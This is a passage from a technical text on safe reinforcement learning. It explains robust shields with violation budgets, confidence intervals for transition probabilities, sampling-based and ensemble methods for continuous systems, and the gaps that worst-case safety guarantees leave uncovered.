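Because of the minimum over actions, a state can have a low $\beta$ even if the agent has tried only one of its actions often. But if $\beta$ at the starting state is above $p$, the method cannot build a shield.

### Passing a violation budget from step to step

A run starts with a violation budget of $y=p$, the highest probability of a violation that the agent may still risk. At each step, the agent chooses its action probabilities $\pi(a)$ and, for each action, a budget $v_a(s')$ for every possible next state. The shield accepts the choice if no next state gets a budget below its $\beta$ and

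$$\sum_a\pi(a)\max_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,v_a(s')\ \le\ y.$$

The budget of the state that the agent then reaches becomes the new $y$.

This keeps the probability of a violation within $p$. Any state in which the run has broken the rule must have a budget of 1, so the expected budget is always at least the probability that a violation has already occurred. The expected budget starts at $p$ and, by the condition above, cannot rise under any model in the set.

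For example, suppose a robot has three states: an aisle, a landing beside the staircase, and the staircase. In the aisle, the robot can wait or drive to the landing, and both always succeed. From the landing, it can return slowly or fast, and the fast return earns more reward. The intervals for the probability of a fall are 0 to 0.02 for the slow return and 0 to 0.10 for the fast one. Then $\beta$ is 0 in the aisle, where the robot can wait forever, 0.02 on the landing, and 1 on the staircase.

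Let $p$ be 0.05. The robot arrives on the landing with its whole budget. If it returns slowly, its budget $v$ for the aisle must satisfy $0.02+0.98\,v\le0.05$, so $v$ is at most 0.031. Always returning fast would need a budget of 0.10. The robot can still return fast with probability 0.375 and slowly otherwise, since $0.375\cdot0.10+0.625\cdot0.02=0.05$, but this leaves no budget for the aisle.

| Trip to the landing | Budget there | Slow return | Highest probability of a fast return |
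|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.050 | Allowed, leaves 0.031 | 0.375 |
| Second, after a slow return | 0.031 | Allowed, leaves 0.011 | 0.13 |
| Third, after two slow returns | 0.020 | Allowed, leaves 0 | 0 |

Before the third trip, the robot has a budget of 0.011, but the landing requires at least 0.02. The shield therefore lets it make this trip with a probability of at most 0.54. If it makes all the slow trips that the shield allows, its worst-case probability of a fall is exactly 0.05.

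If the robot had never tried the fast return, the worst case would be that a fast return is certain to cause a fall. The shield would still let it choose the fast return on its first trip with probability about 0.03, provided it returned slowly otherwise and then stayed in the aisle.

### Risk already taken and risk on other paths

A simpler shield uses only the current state and allows an action if the risk from then on can stay below a threshold. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compute such a shield from stored data and ignore past risk to keep the computation tractable. In the example, this kind of shield would allow every slow return, because each has a risk of at most 0.02. After 100 trips, the worst-case probability of a fall would be 87 per cent.

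*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that a shield whose decisions depend only on the robot's history cannot both be safe and allow every safe policy. In the paper's example, the robot enters one of two rooms with equal probability. Each room offers a harmless action and one that certainly breaks the rule, and the probability of breaking the rule must not exceed 0.5. The robot may therefore take the dangerous action in one of the rooms but not in both. The history doesn't show what the robot would have done in the other room. If the shield allows the dangerous action in both rooms, it is unsafe, and if it blocks the action in either room, it rules out a safe policy.

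Violation budgets avoid the problem because the robot divides its budget before it knows which room it will enter. It can assign 1 to the first room and 0 to the second, or the reverse, or 0.5 to each. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, if $\beta$ is exact, a policy under their shield can earn as much reward as the best policy that is safe under every model in the set.

Their implementation loses part of this advantage. It adds the same margin to $\beta$ in every next state, using the largest margin the condition allows, instead of letting the agent choose the budgets. Each room then gets a budget of 0.5. If only the first room offers a reward for the dangerous action, the robot can take that action only half the time, although always taking it would also be safe. The simplification therefore lowers reward but does not affect safety.

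### Clopper-Pearson intervals

The ambiguity set in *Robust Shielding* consists of a Clopper-Pearson interval for each transition probability. Suppose the agent has taken an action $n$ times and reached a certain next state $k$ times. The upper limit is the transition probability at which the chance of $k$ or fewer occurrences is $\delta_T/2$, where $\delta_T$ is the failure probability allowed for this one transition. The lower limit is the transition probability at which the chance of $k$ or more occurrences is $\delta_T/2$. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) explain in *What Are the Odds?* that the probability that the interval contains the true value is at least $1-\delta_T$, and often higher, whatever that value is.

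With no visits, the interval is $[0,1]$. If the agent has made $n$ visits without ever reaching the next state, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit $u$ solves $(1-u)^n=\delta_T/2$, so

$$u=1-\Big(\frac{\delta_T}{2}\Big)^{1/n}\approx\frac1n\ln\frac2{\delta_T}.$$

The table applies this to the 100-cell warehouse, where each of the 500 state-action pairs has five known next cells. Dividing an overall failure probability of 0.05 equally among the 2,500 transitions gives $\delta_T=0.00002$. The last column shows the limit from Hoeffding's inequality, which Galesloot and colleagues use.

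| Visits without a fall | Clopper-Pearson upper limit | Hoeffding upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.011 | 0.076 |
| 20,000 | 0.0006 | 0.017 |

The two methods differ little when there are few visits. Clopper-Pearson intervals help most with rare events that the agent has had many chances to observe. For probabilities near one half, Meggendorfer and colleagues found that a corrected version of the Wilson score interval was slightly narrower than the Clopper-Pearson interval.

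### Why data cannot prove that a transition is impossible

The upper limit for an unseen transition shrinks with more data but never reaches zero. Suppose the robot has waited in the aisle 20,000 times without falling, and nobody has told it which next states are possible. With the failure probability divided over all 50,000 conceivable transitions, the upper limit on a fall is about 0.0007 per step. The worst-case probability of a fall passes one half after about 960 steps and approaches 1 if the robot goes on waiting. The same is true of every other action, so $\beta$ is 1 in every state and no shield exists for a rule that must hold forever, however much data the robot collects.

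*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a coin that has so far landed only on tails. The probability of eventually seeing heads is 1 if the coin can land on heads at all and 0 if it can't, and no finite run of tails is enough to tell which is the case.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use two remedies. In one version of their shield, the designer supplies the support, for example from a map. In the other, the designer supplies a lower bound $p_{\min}$ on the probability of every possible transition, as in ASE. The agent adds up the lower limits on the probabilities of all the next states it has seen from a state-action pair. Once the total exceeds $1-p_{\min}$, another next state would push the total probability above 1, so the agent treats all unseen ones as impossible.

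How many visits this takes depends on the action. With $p_{\min}=0.05$ and the warehouse's 50,000 conceivable transitions, an action that always leads to the same cell needs 283 visits. An action that leads to one cell with probability 0.9 and to another with probability 0.1 needs about 3,500, because its two lower limits are further below the true values. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019) gives a simpler rule that requires $\ln\delta_T/\ln(1-p_{\min})$ visits, or 270 here. After that many visits, the agent would almost certainly have seen any given transition whose probability is at least $p_{\min}$.

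Both remedies fail if the designer's assumptions are wrong. As with ASE, the agent may never see a hazard rarer than $p_{\min}$, in which case the shield reserves no budget for it.

### Tests with data from a simulator

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their shields on two variants each of three environments.

| Environment | Rule | Required probability |
|---|---|---|
| Media Streaming | Use the fast service at most 50 times in 100 steps | 0.5 |
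| Media Streaming, alternative | Keep a randomly changing danger level at 20 or below | 0.5 |
| Color Bomb Gridworld | Never enter a bomb cell | 0.5 |
| Color Bomb Gridworld, LTL | After a bomb, reach a medic within ten steps and stay one more | 0.99 |
| Pacman | Never meet the ghost | 0.95 |
| Pacman Slippery | The same, with one move in ten going wrong | 0.5 |

For each state-action pair, they drew between 10 and 20,000 samples from a simulator and built intervals with an overall confidence of 95 per cent. They then trained a policy within the shield, using a standard deep-learning method, and averaged the results over three random seeds. For comparison, they built one shield from the true probabilities and another from the observed frequencies alone.

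The agent often earned high rewards with the shield based on observed frequencies, for instance in Pacman, but it frequently broke the safety limit when samples were small or moderate. Both robust shields kept the agent within the limit. With few samples, they made it much safer than required and reduced its reward. With more samples, its reward came close to that under the true probabilities. With the smallest samples, the robust shields sometimes did not exist, as in Pacman Slippery, where $\beta$ at the start was above the limit. The version with unknown support also needed enough samples to establish which transitions were possible.

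The evidence that the robust shields are safe comes mainly from the proof, because the tests are less demanding than they may seem. Four of the six environments allow the agent to break the rule in up to half of its runs. In the first streaming task, the number of fast steps depends only on the agent's choices, so errors in the estimated probabilities hardly affect safety. Each evaluation covered 15 runs, too few to check a limit of 1 per cent. A policy that broke the medic rule in 5 per cent of its runs would complete 15 runs without a violation almost half the time.

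All the samples came from the simulator before the agent began to learn its policy. Every state-action pair got the same number of samples, so the tests do not involve rarely visited states. The guarantee of safety "during learning" covers only policy learning, when the shield is in place. Someone without a simulator would have to collect the samples in the real environment with no shield, including samples of dangerous actions.

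The safety proof would also hold for uneven data, with wide intervals for the pairs the agent has rarely tried. But the bound on lost reward, like the one for RRPO, depends on the widest set at any pair, so a single pair without data can make it useless.

Data from an existing policy usually cover state-action pairs unevenly. Galesloot and colleagues combine their shield with a rule that keeps the old policy's action probabilities for state-action pairs that appear too rarely in the data. On four benchmarks, the shield prevented unsafe policies in most cases, and it improved average and worst-case performance most clearly when data were scarce.

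### Learning the intervals during training

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do without the simulator phase. Their agent knows which transitions are possible and learns the probabilities while it learns its policy:

1. At 95 per cent of steps, the agent takes the best action that the current shield allows. At the other 5 per cent, it picks at random from all actions, including blocked ones.
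2. It records the next state and updates its estimate of the action's value.
3. After every 1,000 runs, it recomputes the intervals and the shield.

The shield allows an action if the agent can then stay safe for the next 100 steps with a worst-case probability of at least 0.95. If no action qualifies, it allows every action whose worst-case probability of staying safe is within 0.01 of the best. Like the shield of Galesloot and colleagues, it ignores past risk.

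This procedure gives no safety guarantee early on. Before the first update, nearly every action looks unsafe, so the agent relies on the fallback rule. When the worst-case probability of staying safe is close to zero for every action, all actions are within 0.01 of the best, so the shield blocks none of them. The random steps weaken protection throughout training, since a run of 100 steps has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one random step.

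The default intervals, which start from a guess and narrow as data arrive, have no statistical guarantee either. Brorholt and colleagues also tested Hoeffding intervals, which have a guarantee for a fixed data set but lose it if the agent repeatedly recomputes them at the same confidence level. Kueffner and colleagues found this error in most earlier work on estimating safety probabilities from repeated sampling. Their own intervals hold at all sample counts simultaneously, and their tool still needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best method.

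Brorholt and colleagues ran each configuration 100 times on five environments. In most of them, the agent had about as many accidents during training with the learned shield as with a shield based on the true probabilities. The final policies were unsafe in 8.3 per cent of runs in an aircraft task, above the 5 per cent threshold, and in at most 4.5 per cent of runs in the other four environments. The results below are from a task where the agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well.

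| Shield | Reward of the final policy | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| True probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Adaptive, default intervals | 8.27 | 3.9% |
| Adaptive, Hoeffding intervals | −2.56 | 0.0% |

The number of steps the shield looks ahead also affected safety. In one task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, each 100 steps long. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the agent took the dangerous road, and 40.1 per cent of its runs were unsafe. With a lookahead of 100 steps, it took the safe road.

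The random steps helped with the exploration dilemma. When Brorholt and colleagues restricted them to allowed actions, the agent generally stopped trying new actions once the shield accepted one route, and in two environments it missed better routes.

A violation budget would let the agent explore without ignoring the shield, much as S-OPS mixes an untested policy with its baseline. In the three-state example, suppose the robot has no data on the landing but knows from the map that waiting in the aisle is safe. Then $\beta$ is 0 in the aisle and 1 on the landing, so the robot may drive to the landing in one run out of 20, starting with the first run. With intervals that hold at all counts, the 5 per cent limit would apply throughout learning. This works only if a safe policy can be derived from the map alone and used as the baseline.

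## Sampled models in place of balls for continuous systems

Shields and L1 balls need a finite list of states. A race car's state consists of real numbers such as position, speed and heading, and the car practically never returns to exactly the same values. Almost every visit count is therefore 0 or 1, which leaves the L1 balls too large to exclude anything. Dividing the state space into cells helps only in small problems. Seven coordinates with ten intervals each already give ten million cells, before counting actions.

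An agent in a continuous system therefore has to learn about states it has never visited from states nearby. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) prove this for deterministic systems in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*. Once the agent has found the largest region that is safe under its current model, it can enlarge that region only if data from inside it provide information about states outside it, which requires some assumption of continuity.

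### Uncertainty that depends on distance

The methods below write the dynamics as

$$s'=f(s,a)+w,$$

where $f$ is an unknown function and $w$ is random noise. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over such functions. Its kernel specifies how strongly the values of $f$ at two points are correlated, usually more strongly the closer the points are. From the data, the agent computes a mean prediction $\mu_n(s,a)$, which serves as the nominal model, and a standard deviation $\sigma_n(s,a)$.

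The standard deviation takes over the role of the visit count. Suppose the prior standard deviation is 1, the noise has standard deviation $\sigma_w$, and the agent has made $n$ visits to a single point. At another point, whose value has correlation $\rho$ with the first, the formula gives

$$\sigma_n^2=1-\rho^2\,\frac{n}{n+\sigma_w^2}.$$

At the visited point, $\rho$ is 1 and $\sigma_n$ is about $\sigma_w/\sqrt n$, so $\sigma_n$ shrinks at the same rate as the radius of an L1 ball. Elsewhere, $\sigma_n$ cannot fall below $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, however often the agent returns to the visited point. With a common kernel and a length scale of one metre, this lower bound is 0.1 at a distance of ten centimetres and 0.8 at one metre. At three metres, the agent learns almost nothing from the visits.

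The ambiguity set contains every function that stays within $\beta_n\sigma_n$ of the mean in each of the $q$ state coordinates. It contains the true $f$ after every run, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if

$$\beta_n=b+\sqrt{2\Big(\gamma_{nH}+1+\ln\frac q\delta\Big)}.$$

Here $H$ is the length of a run, and $\gamma_{nH}$ measures how much $nH$ observations could reveal about $f$. The designer must supply $b$, a limit on the size and roughness of the difference between $f$ and the prior mean. If the floor has a patch of ice with a sharp edge, the true difference may exceed any such limit, in which case coverage fails.

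Gaussian processes become slow with large data sets because the computation grows with the cube of the number of observations. The usual substitute is an ensemble, a handful of neural networks that start from different random weights and learn from the same data. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard method, in which the average of the networks' predictions is the nominal model and their spread around it measures the uncertainty.

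### One cost limit for each sampled model

Finding the worst function in the ambiguity set is intractable, and the greedy shift that solves an L1 ball has no counterpart here. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the set with $M$ functions $f^1,\dots,f^M$ drawn from the Gaussian process before learning starts. Their algorithm, SBSRL, chooses the policy for each run by solving

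$$\max_\pi R(\pi,\mu_n)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\pi,f^m)\le B-\Delta_\zeta\ \text{ for all }m,\qquad U_n(\pi)\ge u_n.$$

The first constraint applies the budget $B$, less a safety margin $\Delta_\zeta$, to every sampled model. The second makes the agent explore by requiring $U_n(\pi)$, the total uncertainty that the policy is expected to encounter in a run, to reach a threshold $u_n$. After each run, the agent clips every sampled function to the updated ambiguity set.

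Sampling whole functions avoids some of the pessimism of rectangular sets. In the earlier two-aisle example, the pallet can be in only one aisle in each sample.

The safety proof does not need the samples to include the worst case. It needs one of them to lie within a small distance $\zeta$ of the true dynamics everywhere, and this replaces coverage of the whole set. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, showed how to ensure it:

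1. A random function with mean zero stays within $\zeta$ of zero everywhere with some probability, written $e^{-\phi(\zeta)}$.
2. The true dynamics differ from the prior mean by a function of size at most $b$. Moving the target from zero to that function lowers the probability by a factor of at most $e^{-b^2/2}$.
3. With $q$ independent coordinates, one draw is therefore close in all of them with probability at least $P=e^{-q(b^2/2+\phi(\zeta))}$.
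4. All $M$ draws miss with probability at most $(1-P)^M$, which is below $\delta$ if

$$M\ \ge\ \frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-P)}.$$

The older scenario methods assume that the true dynamics come from the same distribution as the samples. This proof needs only the limit $b$.

Clipping never moves the close sample further from the truth, as long as the ambiguity set contains the truth. The margin covers the remaining distance. By the same step-by-step argument as the value-difference identity, an error of $\zeta$ per coordinate changes a policy's expected cost by at most

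$$\Delta_\zeta=\zeta\,\sqrt q\;\frac{H^2c_{\max}}{\sigma_w}.$$

A policy whose expected cost is at most $B-\Delta_\zeta$ under the close sample therefore has an expected cost of at most $B$ in the real system. The theorem states that, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, every policy the agent runs keeps its expected cost within the budget. It assumes Gaussian noise, a correct $b$, and at least one policy that stays within the budget by more than $\Delta_\zeta$ under every model in the initial set. That policy has the same role as the safe baseline in tabular learning.

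### How many samples the theorem needs

The required number of samples, $M$, is far too large to draw in practice. With two state coordinates, one action coordinate, runs of 100 steps, costs of at most 1 per step and $\sigma_w=0.05$, $\zeta$ must be about 0.0000035 to keep the margin at 1. For the smoothest common kernel, Prajapat and colleagues cite a bound on $\phi(\zeta)$ of order $(\ln 1/\zeta)^4$ in this case. If the bound's unspecified constant is set to 1, $M$ has more than 21,000 digits.

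Vignola and colleagues call the bound conservative and use 30 samples in their tests with Gaussian processes. At $\delta=0.05$, 30 samples satisfy the theorem only if about one draw in ten lies within $\zeta$ of the truth everywhere.

### When exploration stops

Many algorithms add an uncertainty bonus to the reward, and the designer must tune its weight. SBSRL instead uses an exploration constraint, which has no effect when the policy with the highest predicted reward is already informative enough. If no policy can meet both the safety and exploration constraints, every policy that meets the safety constraint visits only well-known states. The agent then drops the exploration constraint and returns the best of these policies.

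With two further conditions on the kernel, this happens after a finite number of runs, of order $\gamma^3/\varepsilon^2$, and the final policy's reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in a restricted class. This class contains the policies that stay below the budget by a margin slightly larger than $\varepsilon+\Delta_\zeta$ and that the agent can reach from an initially safe policy by gradual changes without using up that margin. The theorem does not cover a better route if every gradual change from the known route to it leads through an obstacle.

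### Tests of SBSRL

In two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, SBSRL stayed within the budget in every run and came close to the best reward. A version that applied the constraint only to the mean prediction exceeded the budget in both tasks.

The number of samples is not the only difference between these tests and the theorem. The main experiments draw a new model at every step instead of keeping one function for a whole run, and they penalise violations in the objective instead of ruling them out. In a separate comparison, samples drawn once before learning, as in the theorem, also produced no violations, while samples redrawn after every run led to small violations on the cart.

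Vignola and colleagues used an ensemble of five networks for a remote-controlled race car. The car had to reach a goal behind tyres. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, and the budget of 15 allowed light contact. Learning began with 25,000 recorded steps from a safe but slow policy. Over 75 further runs, repeated with three random seeds, SBSRL earned more reward than the initial policy and kept its average cost within the budget. A version that used only the average of the networks' cost estimates had higher costs during training.

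### Handing over to a baseline in the middle of a run

SBSRL checks a policy before the run. SOOPER, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, checks every action during the run and hands control to a safe baseline policy when necessary, much as E4 does with its escape policy. Let $C_t$ be the discounted cost so far. The agent takes its intended action $a_t$ only if

$$C_t+\gamma^t\,Q(s_t,a_t)<B.$$

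$Q$ is the expected cost of taking $a_t$ and then following the baseline for the rest of the run. The agent computes it in the nominal model, with a penalty of $\lambda\|\sigma_n\|$ added to the cost of every step. As with the inflated costs of OptPess-LP, the penalty accounts for the worst model in the ambiguity set. The safety proof requires the agent to stay with the baseline once it has switched, although the printed rule alone would allow it to switch back.

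For costs and a kernel of at most 1, the proof sets

$$\lambda=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{(1+\sqrt q)\,\beta}{\sigma_w}.$$

With seven state coordinates, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\beta=4$, the penalty at a point with $n$ visits is about $3{,}800/\sqrt n$ per step. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 150 billion visits, so a practical agent has to use a much smaller $\lambda$.

The paper states that every run's policy keeps its expected cost within the budget with probability at least $1-\delta$. However, the switching rule has the same weakness as E4's, because $Q$ is an average over next states. The proof treats the time of the switch as independent of where the agent lands. In fact, the agent switches in the bad states and keeps incurring costs in the good ones, so its expected cost can exceed the budget. Dividing the budget among next states, as the robust shield does, would solve this.

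SOOPER plans in a simulated copy of the task that ends whenever the rule would switch to the baseline. The final reward is a cautious estimate of what the baseline would still earn, so the agent learns to avoid the switch when it can do better on its own. Without this feature, costs remained high in two tasks. For smooth kernels, the paper also bounds the total reward lost over $N$ runs by a term that grows roughly with $\sqrt N$.

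In five simulated tasks, the agent started with a baseline trained under slightly different dynamics. SOOPER stayed within the budget in all five, and it roughly matched or beat the reward of every other method that did so. It also stayed within the budget when the researchers disturbed each action by up to 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1, noise that the theory does not cover. On the real race car, with a baseline trained in a simulator and five random seeds, SOOPER roughly doubled the baseline's reward, and its average costs again stayed within the budget.

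### What remains with a neural ensemble

All of SOOPER's main experiments and SBSRL's race-car test use ensembles, while the proofs rely on Gaussian processes or assume that the ambiguity set contains the true model. Vignola and colleagues state that their ensemble version is a heuristic that their theorems do not cover.

| Step in the argument | Gaussian process | Neural ensemble |
|---|---|---|
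| The set contains the true dynamics, or one sample is close to them | Proved, if $b$ is correct | No proof |
| If so, a sufficient margin keeps the true cost within the budget | Proved for SBSRL | Still valid for exact costs, but the agent estimates them with another network |
| Learning ends near the best reachable policy | Proved | No proof |

We lack a reason to believe that the networks disagree enough. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a paper on engineering simulations, explains that networks which arrive at similar solutions show little disagreement even if their shared prediction is wrong. Five networks can make similar predictions for a state absent from their training data, whereas a visit count of zero always shows that data is lacking.

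*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) compared the spread of the networks' predictions with their errors in a published five-network model of a four-legged robot. If the spread matched the errors, 68 per cent of the errors would lie within one standard deviation. At 100 steps ahead, only 4.6 per cent did. The published code feeds the average prediction back to all five networks, which keeps their predictions close together. When each network continued from its own predictions, as in SBSRL's ensemble version, the figure rose to 33 per cent. The spread ranked the errors well, with a correlation of 0.90, but a cost limit also depends on their size. Rescaling the spread corrected the share within one standard deviation but not within two, and large errors matter most for safety. Singh used data from one robot and trained no policy, so the effect on costs is unknown.

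In unfamiliar situations, disagreement between models can fail even to rank their errors. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), the correlation between disagreement and error was 0.68 for actions like those in the training data and 0.03 for random actions. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) reports that unfamiliar action sequences multiplied the physical error by 2.6 but the disagreement by only 1.2. Both studies concern models that predict compressed representations of images. SOOPER stayed within its budget with such a model, but in only one task.

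The successful tests had more favourable conditions. Both race-car experiments started with a policy that already drove acceptably, and the networks received new data after every run. In a simulated cart task, SBSRL needed only five networks to stay within the budget, and larger ensembles kept it further from the limit but slightly reduced the reward. These results support using ensembles for gradual changes to a known way of driving, but they do not show that an ensemble would detect a dangerous state far from its data.

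*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an ensemble's predictions only while their uncertainty is below a threshold. This check fails if the networks agree on a wrong prediction. *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) instead uses adaptive conformal prediction, which adjusts the safety margin according to the errors the agent observes. This can correct for underestimated uncertainty along the agent's usual path, but not in states the agent has not visited, where it has observed no errors.

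## What a worst-case guarantee leaves uncovered

Count-based balls, inflated costs and shields all protect the budget by the same argument. If the true transition model $p^*$ lies in the ambiguity set $\mathcal P$, then

$$C(\pi,p^*)\ \le\ \max_{p\in\mathcal P}C(\pi,p)\ \le\ B.$$

A robot whose policy passes this worst-case check can still do serious harm. The ambiguity set may not contain the true model, a single run may go much worse than the average, or the cost function may leave out the harm. There may also be no policy that passes the check.

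### Dynamics that change

The statistical bounds behind these sets assume that each state-action pair has one fixed distribution. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023), a survey, notes that the usual methods of learning a model from data all make this assumption. Suppose 950 of a robot's first 1,000 moves across a floor succeed, then someone waxes the floor and the success probability drops to 0.5. A 95 per cent Hoeffding interval computed from all the data excludes 0.5. If half of the later moves succeed, the interval will not include 0.5 until the robot has made about 109,000 more moves.

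Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, use intervals that can recover faster. Each interval $[\underline p,\overline p]$ has a strength $m$ and counts as much as $m$ earlier observations. After $n$ new visits, $k$ of which led to the next state in question, the end points become

$$\underline p'=\frac{m\,\underline p+k}{m+n},\qquad \overline p'=\frac{m\,\overline p+k}{m+n}.$$

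The strength then grows by $n$, but only up to a cap, so old data gradually lose influence. (The full method has two strengths and uses the lower one when new data contradict the interval.) On the waxed floor, with a cap of 100 and an update every 100 moves, the centre of the interval drops from 0.95 to 0.725, then to 0.61, and reaches 0.51 after 500 moves.

Suilen and colleagues ran their test on a chain of 30 states that the agent had to cross in as few steps as possible. One action moved it forward with probability 0.95 and otherwise sent it back to the start. A second action had these probabilities reversed, and a third had even odds. After 100 to 100,000 runs, the researchers swapped the probabilities so that the worst action became the best. The old policy had needed about 70 steps on average and would now need more than $10^{37}$. Linearly updating intervals, point estimates and the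 L1 balls of UCRL2 all had a cap on old data, but only the linearly updating intervals led to an optimal policy both before and after the swap. They adapted faster with a lower cap. The researchers left out Hoeffding intervals because the guarantees of those intervals "lose all meaning" when the distribution changes.

This flexibility weakens coverage. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) notes that linearly updating intervals need not contain the true model, although in experiments they have been tighter and still sound. Coverage fails because the width of the interval shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, while the typical error of an observed frequency shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. For a transition with probability 0.5, an interval that starts at $[0,1]$ with a strength of 10 and no cap contains the true value in 73 per cent of samples after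 100 visits, 27 per cent after 1,000 and 9 per cent after 10,000.

To keep coverage, the designer has to limit how fast the dynamics can change. Suppose the distribution at a pair shifts by an L1 distance of at most 0.0001 from one visit to the next. If the agent uses only its last $n$ visits, with five known next cells, the ball needs a radius of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{25.4}{n}}+\frac{0.0001\,n}{2}.$$

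The radius reaches its minimum of 0.20 at about 1,360 visits, because adding older data beyond that would only widen the ball.

According to *Act as You Learn* (2024), Lecarpentier and Rachelson limited the rate of change in this way in 2019, but assumed that the agent knows the current environment. For abrupt changes, *Decision Making in Non-Stationary Environments with Policy-Augmented Search* (2024) limits the total change over all states and actions. If that limit is $\eta$ in L1 distance, adding $\eta$ to the radius of every old ball preserves coverage. This works for small changes, such as slight wear on a wheel. But if someone locks a gate, all the probability moves to a different next state. The L1 distance is then 2, the largest possible, so a ball that allows for this change contains every distribution.

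### Conditions that the state omits

A robot's visits to a state-action pair count as independent draws only because of the Markov property. If the state omits something that affects the outcome, a thousand visits may contain very little information.

Suppose the floor is wet on one day in ten, half of all trips on a wet day end in a collision, no trips on a dry day do, and the robot's state does not include the weather. The average collision probability is 0.05. The robot makes 1,000 trips in five days. With probability 0.59 all five days are dry, and the robot then computes a 95 per cent upper limit of 0.003. A limit that should fail in at most 5 per cent of samples therefore fails in at least 59 per cent, because the 1,000 trips include only five observations of the weather. If the robot can detect a wet floor, the designer can add this to the state, and wet floor becomes a rarely visited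 state with a wide ball of its own.

### Averages and single runs

Even with perfect coverage, the budget limits an average. How far a single run can exceed it depends on the spread of the costs. For a run with cost $X$, mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the Chebyshev-Cantelli inequality gives

$$\Pr(X\ge\mu+k\sigma)\ \le\ \frac{1}{1+k^2}.$$

Suppose a run becomes unacceptable at a cost of 10, and a policy's cost has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. The margin between the mean and the threshold is three standard deviations, which still allows up to 10 per cent of runs to be unacceptable. A policy whose runs cost 10 with probability 0.1 and 3.33 otherwise has this mean and standard deviation, and reaches that limit. The figure would be 0.13 per cent if costs were normally distributed, but rare accidents skew the distribution because most runs go well and a few go very badly.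 To guarantee at most 1 per cent without knowing the distribution, the margin has to be about ten standard deviations, and the agent also needs a limit on the standard deviation that holds under every model in the set.

An average over runs is hardest to justify for a robot that never restarts, the case for which Bossens and Bishop designed E4, because it has no other runs to make up for a bad one. Discounting also gives late accidents very little weight. With $\gamma=0.99$, a cost of 100 at step 1,000 adds only 0.004 to the total. An undiscounted violation budget, like the one in the robust shield, avoids both problems if the designer can state as a rule what counts as an accident.

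### Harm without a cost

A designer may write a safety constraint that counts collisions and forget about fire doors. Parking in front of a fire door then doesn't count towards the constraint under any transition model, so no ambiguity set, however large, would rule it out. If the spot is convenient for the next delivery, the robot will park there to maximise reward.

OptPess-LP and DOPE include margins for noisy costs, but these margins do not protect against a harm that never appears in the cost signal. Under E4, which assigns the maximum cost to unknown states, a robot would quickly leave an unknown spot by the fire door, but once the spot was known, it could park there at zero cost.

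### A safe and a fatal action that look alike

Sometimes the worst-case check rejects every useful policy because the agent has no safe way to learn what it needs to know. For example, a robot might have two states, working and broken. While it works, it can wait, which is safe but earns nothing, or press one of two buttons. In model 1, the left button earns a reward of 1 each time and the right button breaks the robot permanently. In model 2, the buttons' effects are swapped.

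Until the robot presses a button, it observes the same things in both models, so any algorithm behaves the same way in both up to that point. Let $x_L$ and $x_R$ be the probabilities that the first button it ever presses is the left or the right one. The robot breaks with probability at least $x_R$ in model 1 and at least $x_L$ in model 2. If the probability of breaking must be at most $p$ in both models, then

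$$x_L\le p\quad\text{and}\quad x_R\le p.$$

In model 1, the robot earns a reward only if it presses the left button first, which happens with probability $x_L$. It can therefore earn at most a fraction $p$ of the best possible reward, and the same holds for model 2. Every safe algorithm loses at least 95 per cent of that reward when $p=0.05$, and the robot waits forever when $p=0$.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call a version of this problem "Heaven or Hell". Their version has no waiting action, so whatever the agent does, in one of the two models it ends up in the bad state with probability at least one half. A ball without data contains both models, but a set with just these two would forbid the same things, so the problem does not come from the ball being too wide. E4 avoids such cases only by assuming a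 limited worst-case diameter.

If every run starts with a new robot, a limit of 0.05 per run lets the agent press each button in one run out of twenty. It then learns which button is good after ten runs on average, and half the time it loses a robot in the process.

### Keeping a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel define safety by whether mistakes are reversible. They call a policy safe if a robot recalled at a random time can return to its home state with at least a chosen probability, given the agent's beliefs about the transition model.

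They prove that deciding whether any such policy exists is NP-hard. Suppose the way home leads through a series of gates with three doors each. Unknown yes-or-no facts determine which doors are open, and one fact can open a door at one gate while closing a door at another. The robot has a chance of getting home only if some combination of facts opens at least one door at every gate. Deciding whether such a combination exists is 3SAT, a standard NP-hard problem. The difficulty comes from facts that affect several states at once, and rectangular sets avoid it by ignoring those links.

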